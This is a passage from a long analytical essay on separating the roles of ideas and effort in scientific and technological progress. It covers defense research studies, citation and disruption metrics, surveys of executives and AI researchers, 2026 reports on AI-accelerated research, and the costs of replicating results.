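The Hindsight teams gave every event that contributed to a weapon the same weight. They argued that a transistor would be little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors leaked and the power came from lead batteries, so the advances were about equally valuable. But some advances may have been much harder to achieve than others, even if the weapon needed all of them. For example, a better capacitor might have been only a year away when the transistor was still ten years away. Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the National Science Foundation, made equal weighting one of his main objections to the project.

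The 95% figure for events with a defense need behind them is also weaker evidence than it looks. The economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg complained in 1979 that studies of this kind treat needs as explanations, although people need many things that nobody invents. For example, an army that wants a lighter howitzer has a reason to look for better steel, but may still not know how to make it.

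The teams estimated that they had described only a third to a half of the events that a more thorough search would have found. The missing events may not matter much, because when two teams studied the same torpedo separately, the longer list contained about 90% of the events on the shorter one, with almost the same distribution of funders and costs. But two teams that follow the same rules will also miss the same older science. All the teams also depended on whoever kept good records. The Minuteman II team noticed that companies gladly supplied reports of their contributions, while government laboratories often had neither the time nor the files.

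TRACES is weaker because it covers only five innovations, which were not chosen at random, and each team applied the categories by its own judgment. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calls the foundation's studies "very unscientific" and accuses it of using them to discredit the Defense Department's results in advance. The Defense Department was not neutral either. Its teams found that it had directly funded 85% of the useful events, although it accounted for only about 60% of the country's spending on this kind of research. Each agency's findings therefore supported the case for its own budget. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering did warn that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research.

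Neither study separates ideas from effort. Undirected research takes money and years of labor, and an engineer working to a deadline can have an entirely new idea. A Hindsight event includes both an idea and some effort by definition, since it runs from conception to first test. The teams recorded how long people waited before starting work on an idea. The median was a few days and the average three to four weeks. These short waits don't show that ideas were scarce or that people tried them as soon as they had them, because the sample contained only ideas that somebody had tested and used. It could not include an idea that had gone untested since 1950 because nobody would pay for it.

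### Three dates

Lag analysis separates the role of ideas from that of effort by comparing three dates. The feasible date is when someone could first have made the advance with the tools, data and knowledge then available. The idea date is when someone first stated the idea, and the demonstration date is when someone showed that it worked. A long gap between the feasible date and the idea date suggests that researchers had the means but lacked the idea. A long gap between the idea date and the demonstration date suggests that the advance still needed effort, compute or tools.

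Physics has a clear example of a long wait for tools. In 1924 and 1925 Satyendra Nath Bose and Albert Einstein worked out that certain atoms, if cold enough, should collect in a single quantum state. Eric Cornell, Carl Wieman and their colleagues first achieved this with a gas in 1995, by cooling rubidium atoms to less than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, which nobody could have come close to doing in 1925. The idea came before the feasible date, so most of the 70 years were spent waiting for the advance to become possible.

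Even here, though, the missing tools depended on ideas that physicists did not yet have. They first had to think of slowing atoms with laser light, which two groups proposed in 1975, and then of cooling them further by letting the hottest ones escape. A larger budget in 1925 could have helped only by paying for a search that might have found these techniques. A long gap after the idea date therefore shows that the field had the original idea, but the field may still have lacked others it needed.

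The hot-air balloon seems to have been delayed by the lack of an idea, not of materials. In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers flew one made of cloth lined with paper, using a fire to heat the air. Europeans had had cloth, paper and fire for centuries. If a balloon was feasible by 1500, the idea came more than 250 years late.

That feasible date is a judgment, however. It could be well before 1500 if only materials matter, or 1766 if the Montgolfiers needed the chemistry of gases, since that was when Henry Cavendish showed that hydrogen is far lighter than air. The later date would shorten the delay to 17 years. Anyone who names a feasible date is making a counterfactual claim that a competent person could have succeeded then, although nobody did. An estimate of how soon a rival would have finished is the same kind of claim.

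The best way to check the judgment is to make the advance using only what people had at the time. In machine learning this is sometimes easy. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits in 1989. Using the old data and a network of the same size, he cut its errors by about 60% with training methods invented since. His version needed more training, but probably not more than a patient group could have managed in 1989. So this improvement could have come some twenty years earlier than it did, if anyone had known what to try. A success like this shows that the advance was feasible by a certain date, but a failure doesn't show that it wasn't, because the person repeating it might have overlooked something.

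Precursors make the idea equally hard to date. In 1709 Bartolomeu de Gusmão showed the Portuguese court a small paper balloon that rose on hot air, and people in China had been sending up paper lanterns long before that. If the idea was that hot air can lift a paper bag, it was centuries old by 1783, and only the effort to build a large one was missing. The idea of building a bag big enough to carry people came much later. Whether this history shows missing effort or a missing idea therefore depends on how one words the idea.

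Defining an idea as the information that tells a competent researcher what to try removes some of this freedom. A vague remark in an old paper then doesn't count, because nobody could have acted on it. It also helps to check who had heard of the precursor, since a proposal that nobody read can't show that a field had the idea but lacked the money. Deciding how much detail a competent researcher would have needed still takes judgment. And in a field as young as alignment, all the dates may fall within a few years of each other, so moving one by eighteen months can reverse the conclusion.

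### Do advances rest on many minor contributions?

Citations also show what the people who made an advance said they had used. They have been the main evidence in a dispute over whether ordinary researchers contribute much. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists later gave the name "Ortega hypothesis" to the claim that major advances rest on many minor contributions. If the hypothesis is true, a field can expect to gain from hiring more people of ordinary ability.

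Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole tested the hypothesis in 1972 by looking at the work American university physicists cited in their best papers. The cited authors came disproportionately from a small group of eminent physicists, and less important papers also relied heavily on this group. The Coles concluded that relatively few physicists produce work that later discoveries use, and suggested that science might do just as well with fewer scientists. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2010, using papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences. They found that the most highly cited papers drew more on earlier highly cited papers than other papers did. They called this support for the "Newton hypothesis", after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

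These tests rely on people citing what they use. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts checked this in the 1980s by reading 15 papers on the history of genetics closely enough to recognize the sources behind them. The papers' references covered only about 30% of the influences they could detect. If authors forget minor sources more often than famous ones, the Ortega hypothesis will fail these tests even if it is true. Both tests also trace influence back only one step. An eminent physicist's paper may depend on dozens of routine measurements, and people who cite the paper have no reason to mention them.

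The Coles' suggestion about employing fewer scientists has a deeper problem. In the earlier model of ten groups looking for the same idea, the group that finds it gets the citations. The other nine made an early success more likely, but citations don't measure that contribution. A funder could safely do without those nine only if it knew in advance which group would find the idea.

Hindsight's evidence supports Ortega's view, at least for engineering. The teams found that hardly any weapon owed much of its improvement to a single contribution or even a handful. The howitzer, the simplest system, needed five to seven, while most of the others drew on roughly 100 to 150 contributions made since 1945. The teams traced some of the most useful work, on guidance systems, airborne digital computers and liquid-fuel rocket engines, to the Navaho, a missile that never entered service. The contrast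 with physics is probably due partly to the methods, since the Hindsight teams interviewed people about small components that no physicist would have cited. But it is also plausible that a missile needs many modest improvements at once in a way that a theoretical paper doesn't.

### The disruption index

Counting citations shows how much people use a paper, but not whether they use it to replace older work or to build on it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed a measure of this for patents in 2017, and other researchers soon applied it to papers. The disruption index sorts later papers into three groups. Let *F* be the number that cite the paper in question but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index is

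D = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

The index D runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and the older work it builds on, and 20 cite only the older work, then D = (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. Most papers that cite the new one no longer cite the older work. If 20 cite only the new paper and 60 cite both, D is −0.4, and most papers that cite the new one still cite the older work too.

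In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years. The average for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, and the average for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers, however, stayed about the same. Many commentators took the falling averages as a sign that science was running out of new ideas. The averages could equally have fallen because follow-up work grew enormously while the supply of disruptive papers held steady, as one would expect if funding had grown faster than the supply of ideas.

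Other researchers doubt that the decline is real, or at least that it is so large. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that when a database has no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are zero, so a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Such gaps are more common in records of older papers, and Holst's group found that removing the affected papers eliminated most of the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains when they allow for this. Alexander Petersen and colleagues also objected that reference lists have become longer. An author who cites 60 papers instead of 20 is more likely to include both a paper and its sources, which lowers the index even if research has not changed. The dispute isn't settled, and the original figure of more than 90% shouldn't be used as a measure of how scarce ideas have become.

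Even a perfect version of the index would not measure how much of an advance came from an idea. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behavior of electrons, which contributed to Kohn's Nobel Prize, was full of new ideas but scores −0.22, because people went on citing the earlier work that it extended. An expensive survey or instrument could score highly with no new idea in it, by making all the older data obsolete. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found that small teams tend to produce more disruptive work than large ones. But the kind of project may determine the size of the team, since people gather a large team when they already know what to build. The finding therefore doesn't establish that small teams supply the ideas and large teams the effort.

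### From papers to patents

Patents also cite papers, which lets analysts follow research into technology without interviewing anyone. In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones mapped these links for 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. They found that 80% of papers with at least one citation led to a patent, directly or through a chain of other papers, and 61% of patents led back to a paper. The typical chain had two to four steps. This is far more contact between research and technology than the Hindsight teams found, but a patent four citations away from a paper depends on it only very loosely.

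In *Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages*, Whitehair and Johnson (2026) returned to the question that had started Hindsight. They linked papers from 2010 to 2015 funded by four US military research agencies to the patents that cited them and the organizations that owned those patents. For each agency, they counted the citations, the different patents and the different owners, and calculated the number of citations per paper. Defense companies accounted for roughly a quarter of the use, and this share was similar for all the agencies.

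Their method has a large advantage over Hindsight's because it starts with the research and works forward, so papers that nobody used still count in the average. But the youngest papers had only about ten years to be used. If the TRACES figures are a fair guide, most of the technology that will use undirected research from 2015 doesn't exist yet.

The kind of citation also affects the result. Patents list references on the front page, where legal and administrative requirements influence the choice, and also cite papers in the text. Whitehair and Johnson describe work by Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi, who found that papers cited in the text are older, come from a wider range of fields and are less often local than those cited on the front page. Using only front-page references would therefore make inventions look more dependent on recent, local research. References in the text are probably a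 better guide to what the inventor knew.

A citation of either kind shows that somebody acknowledged a paper, but not that they needed it. An inventor may add a reference after finishing the work, or cite one of several papers that would have served equally well. People also stop citing the most necessary knowledge. Sherwin and Isenson thought that undirected science mostly reaches engineers as established theory, or through handbooks, textbooks and university courses. Radar depends on James Clerk Maxwell's equations, but its designers learned them as students and had no reason to cite a paper from the 1860s.

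The two papers on the protein BID, published on the same day, show the opposite error. Counting patent citations would give the Boston group more of the credit for what companies did with the finding, but without that group, companies could have read about BID just as early in the other paper.

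## What do researchers say when asked what caused progress?

An author may know which sources they really needed, which a reference list can't show. People who worked on an advance also remember failed attempts, borrowed equipment and useful conversations that no paper records, so economists and survey researchers have asked them what they could not have done without. Their answers are still judgments about what would have happened otherwise, and they come from people with reputations and budgets to protect.

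### Companies' debts to universities

In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1991) surveyed top research executives at a random sample of 76 large American companies in seven industries. He asked what share of the products and processes their companies had introduced between 1975 and 1985 could not have been developed "without substantial delay" if there had been no academic research in the 15 years before each introduction. A delay of a year or more counted as substantial.

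The average across the industries was 11% of new products and 9% of new processes. For another 8% of products and 6% of processes, the companies could have managed without the academic research, but only with much more time and money. The share of new products ranged from 27% in the drug industry to 1% in oil. These industry figures come from few companies, six in drugs and three in oil. The average gives every industry the same weight, and leaving out drugs would lower the average for products from 11% to 8.5%.

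An invention can depend on academic research without being made at a university. Mansfield cited estimates that universities had made perhaps 10 or 15% of drug discoveries, well below the 27% of new drugs that depended on recent academic work. He explained that academics often supply a theory, a finding or an instrument, and a company then makes the invention. For example, work at Stanford and Harvard led to high-resolution nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a technique for studying the structure of molecules, which became indispensable in many chemical laboratories. Asking only who thought of a new chemical would miss this contribution.

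Mansfield's 11% falls between the 0.3% of events that Project Hindsight traced to undirected science and the 70% that the TRACES teams classed as non-mission research. But those studies measured shares of events, while Mansfield measured the share of products that needed at least one academic contribution. A product that drew on 99 contributions from industry and one from academia counts toward his 11% if nobody could have replaced the academic one within a year. His 15-year limit also excludes the period 20 to 30 years before an innovation, when the TRACES teams found the most non-mission research.

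The companies believed that without the academic research, these products and processes would have arrived at least nine years later on average. That is much longer than the few months that often separated rival teams in structural biology, mainly because Mansfield asked the companies to imagine losing all recent academic research, so no other university could have stepped in. Companies would have had to do the work themselves, and he thought they often had little incentive to, because it seemed to be of no direct use or because they could not have kept the benefits. Losing a single professor would usually cause a much shorter delay.

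Mansfield didn't put much trust in the nine-year figure, and he assumed eight years when he estimated that academic research gives society a return of 28% a year. The exact delay matters less than one might expect. Using three years instead of eight still gives a return of about 20%, because his formula discounts later benefits heavily.

He warned that the 28% return applied to the whole investment in academic research, not to an extra dollar. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes spending for the US Congress, made the same distinction between average and marginal returns in a memorandum on his work.

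The National Science Foundation, which had also paid for TRACES, funded the study. But the answers came from company executives, and if they exaggerated anyone's contribution, it was probably that of their own staff. Mansfield (1998) later gathered similar data from 77 companies for 1986 to 1994. According to a summary on AcaWiki, the share was again more than 10%, and the lag between research and product had shortened. The similar results make sampling error a less likely explanation, but executives could have made the same misjudgment both times. Other kinds of evidence support the general conclusion. In *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited*, a review of later research, Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari (2025) report that universities do cause innovation, through the knowledge they create, the people they train and the technology they pass on.

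Mansfield's survey, like Hindsight and TRACES, can't separate ideas from effort. Respondents can help do that only if they answer separate questions about researchers, money and insights.

### Imagining half as much

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked people who publish at major machine learning conferences how much less AI capabilities would have progressed over the past decade with less of a given input. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. It put each question to a random subset of the respondents. The group had asked nearly the same questions for its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and received between 59 and 71 answers to each.

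| Imagined change | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |

The answer about researchers bears most directly on the value of adding labor. AI Impacts told respondents to imagine 500 researchers in place of 1,000, all of the same quality, so nobody could assume that only the weakest would go. Suppose that progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power. If half as many researchers would produce 75% of the progress, the exponent is about 0.42, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 1.33 and having ten times as many multiplies it by 2.6. The 2016 median was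 a 30% reduction in progress, which gives an exponent of 0.51, and ten times as many researchers would then multiply progress by 3.3. A difference of five percentage points in a guess about the past therefore makes a large difference to a forecast, and the same exponent may not hold for a million automated researchers.

Machine learning researchers gave researcher effort the lowest figure of the five in both surveys, so it is unlikely that they were just promoting their profession. They may have been thinking of duplicated work, or of the many papers that nobody uses.

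The 25% for researchers and the 50% for algorithms do not show that ideas matter twice as much as labor, because researchers are an input and insights are partly what they produce. AI Impacts suggested picturing the loss of algorithmic progress as "conceptual insights being half as frequent", which assumes that the search for insights went half as well, whatever the reason. If researchers contributed only by finding insights, and if progress were proportional to insights, the two medians would indicate diminishing returns to labor, since half as many researchers would still have found three quarters of the insights.

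### Losses that add up to 110%

If cheaper hardware and better algorithms contributed separately and together explain all the progress, the losses from halving each contribution should add up to 50%. For example, if hardware accounts for 70% of the progress and algorithms for 30%, halving hardware's contribution loses 35% and halving that of algorithms loses 15%. The two medians from 2022 add up to 110%, and those from 2016 to 100%.

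The respondents may have seen algorithms and hardware as complements. Suppose that progress equals the quality of algorithms times h^0.66, where h is the amount of hardware a dollar buys. If hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a dollar buys a quarter as much, and 60% of the progress disappears. If algorithms are half as good, 50% disappears. One person could therefore give both median answers without contradiction. The losses add up to more than 100% because progress that depends on both inputs is counted in each loss, just as the shares of a group's cancers attributed to smoking and to alcohol can add up to more than 100%.

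The answers could also reflect double counting rather than multiplication. Machine learning researchers test ideas by running them, so cheaper hardware also helps them find better algorithms. A respondent who considers this will include some of the loss from worse algorithms in the answer about hardware, then count it again in the answer about algorithms. Asking about the loss of both inputs together could distinguish the two explanations. The multiplication model predicts a loss of 80%, but the loss would be only a little over 60% if more expensive hardware reduces progress mainly by slowing the search for algorithms. AI Impacts asked about each input separately, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

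The answers about funding are inconsistent with the other answers even if computation and researchers are complementary. A field with half the money could buy only half as much computation and employ half as many researchers. In the multiplication model, halving computation leaves 63% of the progress, and halving the number of researchers leaves 75% of that, or 47% of the original amount. The loss should therefore be about 53%, but the median answer was 35%. The 2016 answers have the same problem, with a predicted loss of about 50% and a median of 40%. Laboratories might have coped by dropping their least useful projects, which would make the smaller figure reasonable. More likely, most people answered each question quickly and didn't work out what half a budget would buy.

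The wording of the questions may also have influenced the answers. In 2016, AI Impacts gave 50% and 20% as example answers to the question about researchers, and 75% and 20% for the question about hardware. The median answers were 30% and 50%, each near the middle of the range between the examples. People who had no firm opinion could easily have chosen a number in that range.

The medians also may not match any individual's opinion. In 2016 each participant received a random three of the five questions, so only about three in ten received both the hardware and algorithms questions. AI Impacts made a similar point about another result in the 2022 survey, where the median probability was higher for a specific route to human extinction than for extinction from AI in general. Different random groups had answered those two questions, so their answers didn't have to be consistent. AI Impacts has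 published the anonymized 2022 data, so someone could check whether individuals who answered both the hardware and algorithms questions also gave losses that add up to more than 50%.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports another expert survey, which provides some support for complements. Participants considered the opposite case, in which researchers had unlimited computing resources, and 51.2% expected the rate of progress in AI research to rise by 100% or more. The power of 0.66 implies that tripling hardware would be enough to double progress, so nearly everyone should have expected at least a doubling from unlimited hardware. Only about half did, which suggests that many experts thought progress would soon run into a shortage of something else, such as ideas or people. The comparison is loose because different people answered the two surveys, several years apart.

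### A larger survey with a similar puzzle

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the five questions in an autumn 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. The response rate was 15%, and checks for participation bias found nothing that would change the results much. The slower fall in hardware costs again had the largest estimated effect. Researcher effort and algorithmic progress had the smallest, although algorithms had tied for second in 2022. The estimates for the five inputs were fairly close, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress.

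The larger sample reduces random error but doesn't help if people misunderstood the task. For every input, far more respondents than expected answered 0%, meaning that halving it would have made no difference, or 100%, meaning there would have been no progress at all. Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misread the question. People who saw "how much less progress" may have written down how much progress would remain. A respondent who made this mistake and believed that halving an input would change nothing would write 100% instead of 0%.

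Answers elsewhere in the survey depended heavily on wording. Respondents asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away. Others were asked to estimate the probability for particular years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away. The questions about causes had only one wording, so nobody knows how much a different wording would change those answers. Respondents also already knew how the decade had turned out, so hindsight bias may have affected what they said.

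Most researchers who publish conference papers have never seen a large laboratory's accounts or its list of failed training runs. They know their own subfield and read about the rest. The survey respondents were also describing the decade before 2023, when AI systems did little of the research. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads these surveys, replied to a question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon". Even that round came too early to cover the large-scale use of AI agents in research, for which the best available testimony comes from the laboratories and the few outsiders they have given access.

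### What laboratories and evaluators reported in 2026

Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its progress within two months. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment, both forms of effort. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains.

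Both accounts could be true, although they sound contradictory. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs increasing research effort to keep its index rising at the same rate. AI could have supplied the additional effort and kept progress from slowing. It would then be a major factor in the gains without having caused any acceleration. If the trend already included AI's help, that help would not explain why one model was above the trend. Alternatively, Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely, or the company's view may have changed since October.

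Both accounts come from Google DeepMind, whose staff have the best access to its data but also an interest in how its progress is described. A report of steady progress reassures governments that worry about AI development getting out of control. An executive explaining why new models arrive so quickly has a reason to make the laboratory's methods sound impressive. The October account deserves more weight because it includes a measured trend and a figure for human involvement that an outsider could in principle check.

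In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore can't see much of the support for METR's conclusion.

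METR depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also studies the risks of rapid AI progress, so evidence of acceleration makes its work look more important. In a separate review, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so it was at least willing to contradict its host. Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate the acceleration. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but its safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

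METR's claim that AI accounts for "most" of the speed-up avoids some of the trouble with dividing credit. If AI help alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast, extra compute alone 1.25 times as fast, and the two together twice as fast, then taking away the AI help would remove 75% of the increase. The Shapley value and a logarithmic split both attribute 68% of the increase to AI, and adding AI help alone to the starting point produces 60% of it. When one input matters this much more than the other, every rule gives it most of the credit, so "most" can be a sound claim even though an exact percentage would not be.

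"AI helping with research" could mean effort, such as running experiments, or ideas about which experiments to run. A laboratory could find out how much of each it was getting if researchers recorded, before anyone knew the result, where each proposal came from and whether they had already planned to try it.

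## What does it cost to repeat a result once its idea is known?

Companies usually keep better records of what a project cost than of who came up with each idea. Economists have used these cost records to compare the cost of developing a new product with the cost of copying it. The replication cost ratio is the cost of repeating a result once its idea is known, divided by the cost of first obtaining it. If a company spent $100 million on a new drug, and a rival who knew the idea could produce the same drug for $10 million, the ratio would be 10%.

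A team that repeats a result starts with the idea that the first team had to find. If having the idea lets the second team spend a tenth as much, the idea seems to have been the scarce part. If the second team has to spend as much as the first, the idea helped little, and the advance seems to have needed mostly effort. Both conclusions can be badly wrong, but the measurements are worth looking at first.

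### Copying commercial products

The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, made the first measurements of what it costs to imitate a product. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Mansfield reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitating a product cost about 65% as much as creating it, on average, and took about 70% as long. The cost ratio was below 40% or above 90% for about half of the products, and about one in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to create.

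These costs covered everything from applied research to the start of sales, including the specification, a prototype or pilot plant, factories and equipment, and starting up manufacturing and marketing. An imitator has to pay for a factory whether or not it knows the idea. Suppose a company spends $40 million on research and $60 million on a factory and launch, and an imitator spends $5 million on research and the same $60 million on its own factory and launch. The ratio of the imitator's cost to the original cost is 65%, even though knowing the idea saved seven-eighths of the research spending. Mansfield's average therefore doesn't measure how much the imitators saved on research. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, did find that the share of the original cost that went to research helped explain why the ratio differed between products.

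Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) avoided much of this problem by asking companies in 127 lines of business what it would cost to duplicate a rival's innovation, as a percentage of the rival's research and development costs alone. Harabi, in *Innovation versus Imitation*, put similar questions to 358 Swiss firms in 1988. The median answers were close:

| Kind of innovation | United States, new products | Switzerland |
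|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 80% |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 50% |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 70% |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 40% |

The unpatented products are the better guide to the value of an idea, because a patent forces imitators to find a legally different way of doing the same thing, and that expense is unrelated to how hard the idea was to think of. Even without a patent, companies expected to spend roughly half the original cost to imitate a rival's product.

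Major innovations had higher ratios than typical ones. This is more likely because major products are harder to engineer, even for people who know the idea, than because ideas mattered less for them.

All these figures describe firms that were well placed to imitate. Companies told Levin and colleagues that only three to five firms could typically duplicate a major innovation. Of Mansfield's 48 products, 34 already had an imitator, and for the other 14 he relied on the innovating company's estimate of the imitation cost. He found that products that were cheaper to imitate were more likely to attract an imitator within four years, so the costs for the 34 imitated products are probably lower than the cost of copying an average product.

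### Paying for the failures

The main objection to the replication cost ratio is that it overstates the idea's share. Someone who knows the answer doesn't have to repeat the first team's failed attempts, so the ratio credits the effort spent on those attempts to the idea.

Suppose a company wants a coating that survives high temperatures. Its chemists list 20 plausible compounds, and any competent chemist would have written the same list. Each test costs $10,000. Nineteen compounds fail, the twentieth works, and turning it into a product costs another $100,000, for a total of $300,000. A rival who learns which compound worked needs one test and the same development, which cost $110,000, or 37% of what the company spent. The other 63% is the $190,000 spent on the nineteen failed tests, so it should be attributed to laboratory time rather than to an idea. The company could have found the answer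 sooner by testing all 20 compounds at once.

Luck affects the ratio too. If the chemists had tested the compounds in random order, they would have needed 10.5 tests on average, and a typical company would have had a ratio of about 54%. If the first compound had worked, the ratio would have been 100%.

Now suppose that nobody had a list. The industry goes without a good coating for fifteen years, until one chemist thinks of a compound that no one else would have considered, and it works on the first test. Her company spends $110,000, and so does the rival that copies it. The idea was the only thing the industry lacked, but the ratio is 100%, which would suggest that the idea contributed nothing. The ratio is lower for the routine search than for the rare insight, the reverse of what it is supposed to show. One could add fifteen years of other companies' failures to the original cost, but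 then someone has to decide whose failures count.

The saving is better understood as the information's value to a rival who would otherwise have repeated the search. It doesn't show whether the first team got the information through insight or hard work. Funders need to know which, because money can buy more tests from a list but may not buy an idea nobody has. They can find out by measuring a third cost, which is what another team spends on the same problem without being given the answer. If that team succeeds after spending about as much as the first, ordinary effort was enough. If it spends ten times as much and still fails, the idea was probably scarce.

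Failures also produce information that a report of the final success leaves out. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes AI agents that were allowed 50 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. The system kept a written record of lessons from earlier experiments. Without that record, the agents used some of their experiments to retry settings that had already failed. A team that copies a published result exactly can avoid such failed experiments, but it may have to go through them again as soon as it changes anything.

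### Skills that builders learn in person

Copying can also be expensive when the idea is simple. The ratio then overstates the importance of effort, because the imitators lack practical knowledge rather than money.

In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Its inventors had persisted although others assured them the principle could not work. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied how the invention spread, wrote in *The TEA Set* (1974) that the idea behind the first version was very simple in retrospect. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built one such laser could build another in a few days.

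In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning people who had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with them. Even visits often weren't enough, because the builders didn't know which details mattered. One had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked.

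One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both groups' lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

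The unsuccessful groups lacked what Collins called tacit knowledge, which people have without having written it down and may be unable to write down. An analyst who saw only a struggling laboratory's accounts would find a high replication cost and conclude that the idea had been the easy part, when one piece of information about banister rail would have saved the laboratory much of its effort. The laser has no single replication cost ratio, because it was cheap for an experienced builder to repeat and very expensive for a newcomer. Mansfield similarly found in interviews that when a product cost as much to imitate as to create, the reason was often that the innovator had know-how from related products that its patents did not disclose.

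Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove that they have done something, but never enough for others to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. More openness would have made the result easier to repeat, though some difficulty would perhaps have remained. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but one American group that decided to follow it still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

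A second result took much longer to repeat. Russian physicists had measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating after it is set in motion. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that nobody in the West matched their result for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. He attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

Public documents are sometimes enough to repeat a result. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design one from unclassified sources alone. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of this project, the Nth Country Experiment. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The physicists and their supervising committee communicated only in writing,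 to prevent unintended hints. The laboratory planned for one year, but the work took three. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible design.

This result doesn't contradict Collins, because the physicists repeated only part of the advance. They produced a design, but nobody built it. Dividing their three person-years by the labor of the wartime bomb project would give a tiny but meaningless ratio, since the wartime scientists also made and tested weapons. The three were also not typical newcomers. The official who introduced their briefings put them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded.

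They also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built, which the wartime physicists had not been sure of. The British laser builders had a similar advantage, since most of them had read a short note in *New Scientist* reporting that the Canadian laser worked. Knowing that something is possible makes a long search much more worthwhile, even if it doesn't help anyone decide what to try. Imitators may therefore save some effort just by knowing that somebody succeeded, even before they learn how.

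### Giving AI agents the idea, or withholding it

The third cost, that of solving the problem without the answer, is hard to measure with people because experts can't forget a famous result. The experiment is easier with AI agents, since researchers can give many copies of the same agent the same budget and tell only some of them the idea.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known advances in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight specified chips. By May 2025, competitors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3 in 21 successive records. The benchmark turns the steps from one record to the next into 19 tasks, leaving out one record that came purely from a software upgrade. In each task, the agent received the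 program behind one record and tried to match the next. It worked either without hints or with a description of the change in one or more of three formats: pseudocode (an outline close to a real program), ordinary prose, and a short imitation of a research paper.

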